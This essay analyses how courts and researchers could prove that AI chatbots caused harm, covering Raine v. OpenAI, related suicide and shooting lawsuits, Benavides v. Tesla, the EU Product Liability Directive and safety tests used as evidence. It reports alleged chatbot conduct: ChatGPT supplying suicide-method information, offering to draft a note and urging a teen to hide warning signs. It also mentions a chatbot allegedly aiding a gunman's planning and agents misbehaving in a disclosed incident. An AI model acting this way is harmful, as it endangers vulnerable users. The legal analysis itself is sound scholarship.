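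Linking chat logs to medical records, with the patients' consent, would deal with more of these problems. Researchers could see what the chatbot wrote, which version wrote it, and whether the first signs of delusion appeared before or after heavy use began. If 20% of healthy people are heavy users, a case-control study would need about 230 patients with a first psychosis, and as many people without one, to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of psychosis. Several large hospitals together could recruit that many.

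Asking for consent also biases the sample, because a patient who believes that a company is spying on him is unlikely to hand over his conversations. Researchers could check how much this matters by comparing patients who consent with those who refuse on age, diagnosis and reported chatbot use. Doctors would then have to ask every psychiatric patient about AI use, as Bergson and colleagues recommend, not only those whose delusions involve a chatbot.

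## Court cases: what counts as proof that a model caused harm

When a family sues, a judge and jury have to decide on the evidence the two sides bring, even if nobody has finished the epidemiological study that would show whether the model caused the harm. Most of the chatbot cases have not reached that stage and so far consist of allegations and denials.

### How a court tests cause

In California, where many of the lawsuits against OpenAI are, jurors decide whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm. The state's standard jury instruction defines this as a factor that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm. It must be more than remote or trivial, but it doesn't have to be the only cause. The instruction usually adds the but-for test: conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it.

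The two tests differ when each of two causes was enough by itself. If two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed, neither is a but-for cause, but both are substantial factors. In *Rutherford v. Owens-Illinois* (1997), the California Supreme Court relaxed the rule further for asbestos. A worker with cancer has to show only that a company's product contributed substantially to his risk, not that its fibres started the tumour. Someone who developed psychosis after talking to several chatbots for months might ask for the same treatment. But scientists already agreed that asbestos causes cancer, and they have no such agreement about chatbots and psychosis.

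A causal chain can also be improbable even when each link is probable. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a check for drug interactions would have changed the chatbot's answer to the man with the ulcer, a 60% chance that he would then have left the ibuprofen in his cabinet, and an 80% chance that he wouldn't have bled without it. The chance that the missing check caused his ulcer is then 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8, or 43%. Jurors would probably find for him if they considered the links one at a time, but not if they multiplied the probabilities.

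Proving cause may still not be enough, because courts limit liability to the kinds of harm a defendant could reasonably foresee, and someone else's deliberate act can break the chain of causation. A crime usually doesn't break it if the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless, as when a landlord ignores a broken lock and a burglar walks in. Courts have traditionally treated suicide as the person's own act, which breaks the chain. *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeal, allowed exceptions, including one for when the defendant's negligence causes a mental condition in which the person can't resist the impulse.

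The defendant must also have owed a duty of care. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the California Supreme Court held that church counsellors who were not licensed therapists had no duty to refer a suicidal young man to professional help. A chatbot company could compare its product to those counsellors, although, unlike the church, it may be selling advice to hundreds of millions of people.

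Judges also decide which experts the jury may hear. Under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), federal judges consider whether others can test an expert's method, its error rate, and whether it has passed peer review and gained acceptance. When that case returned to the appeals court in 1995, the court excluded experts who could not show that a drug for morning sickness more than doubled the risk of birth defects. A small relative risk can therefore end a case before trial. California's state courts have their own tests, which generally require relevant scientists to have accepted a new scientific technique.

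Transcript resampling would do well on some of these criteria, because another expert can repeat the reruns and calculate the error. But it is new, and the investigations of Mythos 5 got very different results from edits in different places. A judge could reasonably ask an expert to justify the choice of where to edit the transcript before letting a jury see the percentages.

### Raine v. OpenAI

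Adam Raine, a Californian schoolboy, started using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, mainly for homework. He died by suicide on April 11, 2025, aged 16. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August 2025.

No jury has yet weighed the allegations in the *First Amended Complaint*, written by the family's law firm, Edelson PC. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT became Adam's closest confidant, gave him information about ways to end his life and offered to draft a suicide note. When he wrote that he wanted his family to find a sign of his plans and stop him, ChatGPT allegedly urged him not to leave the sign where they would see it.

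The complaint blames OpenAI's instructions to the model. Until May 2024, OpenAI told ChatGPT to refuse to discuss self-harm. According to the complaint, OpenAI then told it to stay in such conversations, and in February 2025 removed suicide from the list of disallowed content. The instructions still prohibited the model from encouraging self-harm.

OpenAI answered in November 2025 that a full reading of the chats shows that Adam's death "was not caused by ChatGPT". Carrier Management (2025) reports that the company counted more than 100 times when ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources or people he trusted. OpenAI also said that Adam had described having suicidal thoughts for several years before he used ChatGPT, and had said that people around him ignored his cries for help. The filing, as quoted by Futurism, attributes the harm, to the extent that it had any cause, to Adam's "misuse"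 of the product. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act.

### What the full log can settle

Unlike the man with the ulcer, the Raines and OpenAI both have a long written record. That record settles some of these disputes but provides little evidence on others.

| Dispute | What the log can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
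| Did ChatGPT direct Adam to help? | Each referral and the replies around it | Whether firmer replies would have saved him |
| Was he already at risk? | What he wrote about earlier years | What would have happened without ChatGPT |
| Did other people ignore him? | That he told ChatGPT so | Whether they did |
| Did the new instructions matter? | How replies changed after February 2025 | How the model would have replied under the old ones |

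Both sides can quote accurate numbers. Fortune (2025) reports that Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT 1,275 times, and that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm. ChatGPT's hundred referrals amount to about one for every thirteen times it mentioned suicide. What came right after each referral probably matters more than the number of referrals or mentions, because a chatbot can give a helpline number and then continue the dangerous part of the conversation.

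OpenAI complained in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the family had quoted the transcripts selectively, and it gave them to the court under seal. By mid-December the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed. Reading the full transcripts should help the jury, though a count of referrals is also selective.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to about Adam's history, because the complaint itself quotes him telling ChatGPT that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. Under tort law, a victim's vulnerability generally doesn't excuse the defendant. But the earlier risk makes it harder to establish but-for causation, meaning that Adam would not have died without ChatGPT's involvement, and a transcript can't settle that question. A lawyer for the family told PolitiFact that ChatGPT was the last thing Adam talked to. That timing doesn't prove the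 conversation caused his death, although a different reply at that point could clearly have made a difference.

The complaint also relies on timing. It alleges that Adam went from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April because of the February instructions. But a teenager whose distress was growing for other reasons might have done the same. OpenAI could test the claim by checking whether conversations about suicide grew longer among its other users after February 12. The family's lawyers could ask the court to order OpenAI to hand over that data. Experts could also rerun his conversations under the old instructions, if OpenAI supplied the same version of the model and everything its memory feature had stored about him.

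The misuse defence seems weaker to me for an AI model than for a drill or a car, because California law excuses a manufacturer only when the misuse was so extraordinary that nobody could reasonably have foreseen it.

OpenAI will struggle to argue that conversations about suicide are extraordinary, because it later estimated that over a million users a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

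### The other cases against OpenAI

In February 2026, the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) grouped twelve cases in San Francisco, including the Raines', and paused them until a judge was assigned. OpenAI supported the grouping and the Raines opposed it. The plaintiffs assert in their petition that chatbots like ChatGPT can cause psychosis. The court granted the petition but decided only that the cases were similar enough to manage together.

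Judge Ethan Schulman approved the plaintiffs' legal team in August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that the group of cases had grown to 33 lawsuits by December 1. The two sides still disagree about whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. If it is a service, the families can't use the stricter rules of product liability and have to rely on claims such as negligence.

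In one of the newer cases, the family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026, alleges that ChatGPT introduced dark philosophical ideas unprompted. A complete log is useful for such a claim because it can establish who raised a subject first. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reports that, by his father's count, "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" appeared 32 times in three sessions. A word count like this shows what the conversations were about but provides little evidence of their effect.

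The attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI on October 14, 2026. Florida had sued in June. In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain that the states mainly accuse OpenAI of deception, for calling its products safe when they were harmful. The alleged harms include encouraging suicide and delusions, and giving dangerous medical advice.

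These suits avoid much of the difficulty of proving cause, because a state that sues over deceptive claims generally doesn't have to show that the product injured a particular person. It has to show what the company told the public and why that was misleading, so internal test results may matter more than anyone's medical history. The drawback is that a state could win without establishing that ChatGPT harmed anybody.

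A widow alleges that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed her husband, so her case must connect the model to the harm through another person's crime. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the suit, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. It argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting. The widow replies that the First Amendment's protection of free speech does not shield the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

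Foreseeability depends on what the gunman typed. OpenAI's argument is strong if he asked only about things that thousands of harmless people ask about, but much weaker if he described his intentions. Since *Tarasoff v. Regents* (1976), California has required psychotherapists to take reasonable steps to protect an intended victim when a patient poses a serious danger. A court would have to extend that rule considerably to cover a chatbot company, and Florida's law is separate.

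### Cases that reached a verdict

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a jury had to divide responsibility between a person and a piece of software. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on, when he dropped his phone and bent to look for it. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the vehicle, and badly injuring Dillon Angulo. Tesla argued that McGee was solely to blame, and pointed out that he had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the automatic speed control.

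In August 2025 the jury put 67% of the responsibility on McGee and 33% on Tesla. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal, and in February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict.

The 33% is Tesla's share of the fault, not the probability that it caused the crash. The jury decided that Tesla's defective design was a cause of the crash and then compared Tesla's conduct with the driver's. Juries routinely divide blame by judging how badly each party behaved, whereas reruns of Anthropic's incidents gave no way to divide it.

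The car's data mattered because it showed what Autopilot had detected in the seconds before the crash. Tesla said for years that it could not find the data, until an expert working for the plaintiffs recovered it from the car's computer. A developer that controls the only chat logs could also say it cannot find them, and the family would have no car computer from which to recover them. Vehicle data also covers more of the causal chain, because it records steering, speed and braking up to the impact, whereas a chat log does not record what the user decides and does after the conversation.

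The social-media trials are closer to the chatbot cases, because the injuries were psychological. Bloomberg Government's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026) reports that juries in New Mexico and California found social-media companies liable for harm to minors in March 2026. The New Mexico case was a consumer-protection suit by the state, like those now facing OpenAI. In the Los Angeles case, a young woman known as K.G.M. blamed Instagram and YouTube for her depression and anxiety, while Meta pointed to troubles in her family. The jurors awarded her $6 million. The substantial-factor test allowed them to find the companies liable even if they accepted that her home life had also harmed her.

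That is encouraging for the Raines, since OpenAI also points to earlier risk factors. But K.G.M. sued over features such as endless scrolling, while the Raines' claims depend heavily on what ChatGPT wrote, which gives OpenAI a stronger basis for a free speech defense. Appeals courts could still change the results. Nearly 3,000 similar cases remain in Los Angeles, and Daily Journal's *Judge sets two new social media addiction trials for 2027* reports that the next round of test cases after the second trial will start on March 16, 2027. Verdicts in several plaintiffs' cases will be a better guide to how juries treat this evidence than one award.

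A settlement provides even less evidence about cause. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle *Garcia*, the Florida case over a teenager's death, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused the death. In an earlier ruling, the judge was not prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. Tech Justice Law, which represents families in several of these cases, overstated that ruling by summarising it as holding that chatbot output is not protected speech.

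### When the defendant runs out of money

In December 2026 the bankrupt Character.AI reported, in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, that a buyer had bid just over $32 million for its platform, subject to court approval. The damages against Tesla in *Benavides* were more than seven times that amount. Bankruptcy normally pauses lawsuits against a company, and people with unproven injury claims have to compete with its other unsecured creditors for what is left.

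Bankruptcy also puts evidence at risk. TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026) describes the states' objection to selling the conversations. The company says user data will move to the buyer, except the accounts and data of people under 18. Excluding those records protects children's privacy, but a parent would need them to sue. The bankruptcy court could require someone to preserve them under seal until the claims are resolved.

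### Rules that make proof easier

EU member states have until December 9, 2026 to write the new Product Liability Directive into national law. People in a country that misses the deadline may have to rely on its old rules for a while. The directive covers only products that reach the market after that date, but a substantial update can count as a new product, which matters for chatbots that change every few months.

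Claimants must still prove a defect, an injury and a causal link, but the directive gives them several kinds of help:

- If a claimant presents enough to make the claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence that it holds.
- If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- If the product was defective and the injury is of a kind typically consistent with that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused it.
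- If technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court presumes it.

The company can rebut any of these presumptions. The directive's preamble lists having to explain the inner workings of an AI system as an example of excessive difficulty.

Suppose the man with the ulcer lived in Germany and used a chatbot released after the deadline. His screenshots and hospital records would probably make his claim plausible, so the court could order the developer to produce the full context and its tests on drug interactions. If the developer refused, the court would presume a defect. Bleeding is the typical result of taking ibuprofen with warfarin, so the court could presume the causal link too. The developer could still win by proving that the man had been taking ibuprofen for weeks before he asked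 the chatbot.

Claims over bad advice may fail because the directive covers software but not information as such. In *Krone* (2021), decided under the old directive, the EU's top court considered a newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. The court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A developer could argue that the same reasoning applies to its chatbot's answers. The better view is that chatbots are different because their software produces the advice, whereas a newspaper only carries it, but the courts have not yet decided this.

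Companies object that presumptions will make them pay for harm they didn't cause. The objection has some merit where general causation is in doubt, as with psychosis, because an illness can look typical of a defect that didn't cause it. It is much weaker for drug interactions, where the science is settled and the company holds the missing records. A more practical problem is that the disclosure rule covers only evidence the company has, so a developer that deletes its logs after a month may have nothing to disclose.

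California made a smaller change with AB 316, which took effect in January 2026 and bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Aesop Academy (2026) reports that several of the suits against OpenAI cite it. The law expressly lets defendants contest causation and foreseeability and blame other people, so it would not bar OpenAI's main arguments in *Raine*. It will matter more when an agent does something nobody told it to do.

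### When a safety test becomes evidence

The Raines' complaint uses the document that OpenAI published with GPT-5 in August 2025 to show what the company knew. The document reports that GPT-4o, the model Adam used, scored 100% on requests for self-harm instructions when each test was a single prompt, but 73.5% when the tests were conversations with several turns. The complaint concludes that OpenAI had tested the model in the wrong way and hidden the danger.

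The lower score is good evidence that GPT-4o had a weakness and that OpenAI could test for it. It is weaker evidence of what OpenAI knew while Adam was alive, because the company published the score four months after his death. To prove that OpenAI knew, the family needs the date when it first ran such a test. The 26.5% failure rate also shouldn't be read as the rate in ordinary use.

It is hard to say whether OpenAI knew about Adam if its monitoring software flagged 377 of his messages but no employee read them. A ruling that it did know would give developers a reason to respond to flags, but also a reason to flag fewer messages.

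The rules of evidence protect only some of what a company does after an incident. California doesn't let plaintiffs use a later safety improvement to prove negligence, so that companies won't be afraid to make one. Its courts do allow such evidence in strict liability cases. OpenAI's new parental controls could therefore be inadmissible on the Raines' negligence claim but admissible on their strict liability claim. Investigations often get less protection than repairs. In *Rocky Mountain Helicopters v. Bell* (1986), a federal appeals court allowed evidence of tests a manufacturer ran after a crash, because a test is not a safety improvement.

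Whether this discourages testing depends on what a fix would cost. Suppose a developer sees a 10% chance that its safeguards fail in long conversations. If they fail, it expects to pay $50 million in claims, or $150 million if a jury learns that it knew about the flaw. A test costs $1 million. If a fix costs $20 million, testing and fixing any flaw costs an expected $3 million, against $5 million for not testing, so the developer tests. If a fix costs $60 million, the expected cost of testing rises to $7 million, so not testing is cheaper. If juries punished a failure to test as heavily as knowing about the flaw, not testing would cost an expected $15 million, and the developer would test in both cases.

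A company's disclosures can also be used against it in court. Bernard and Hendrix report that the October suits cite OpenAI's own admissions about an incident in which its agents misbehaved, and that Iowa brings a separate claim over how OpenAI tested autonomous agents. Company lawyers who read those complaints will probably advise disclosing less in the future.

Under a compromise in American aviation law, nobody can use the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about an accident in a suit for damages, but the parties can use its investigators' factual reports. A similar rule for AI could keep an outside investigator's opinion on cause from the jury while giving both sides the transcripts, test scores and reruns. Giving developers immunity for everything they test would go too far because it would hide the best evidence from the people they injured.

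### A lawsuit based on a forecast

On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to prevent future harm by stopping OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division from developing more advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

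The title of Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* suggests that lawyers were sceptical of this kind of suit. California's unfair competition law allows private plaintiffs to sue only if they have lost money or property. The state's supreme court held in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023) that an organisation can meet this requirement by diverting its resources to fight the practice it is challenging. A nonprofit could therefore sue without first proving that the danger is real.

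Courts sometimes stop a dangerous activity before it hurts anyone. In *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981), the Illinois Supreme Court upheld an order closing a toxic waste site above an old mine, after experts testified that the ground would sink and the chemicals would probably escape. One judge added that courts should require a lower probability of harm when the possible harm is severe. In 2010, a federal appeals court rejected a suit that sought to stop the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, over fears that it would destroy the Earth. The court held that a speculative fear was not enough.

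The executives' warnings put the AI suit somewhere between these cases. Nobody running the collider thought it might end the world, and a company's own statements are usually admissible against it. But "could threaten humanity" is not a probability, and the plaintiffs would also have to show that stopping five American companies would reduce the danger even though developers elsewhere could continue.

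If a court requires a lower probability of harm when the harm would be severe, the estimate of that probability matters more. With eight billion people at stake, a 1% chance of extinction means 80 million expected deaths, and a one-in-a-billion chance means eight. The judge would need some reason to believe that the true probability is nearer 1% than one in a billion, and the companies' published tests don't measure that probability.
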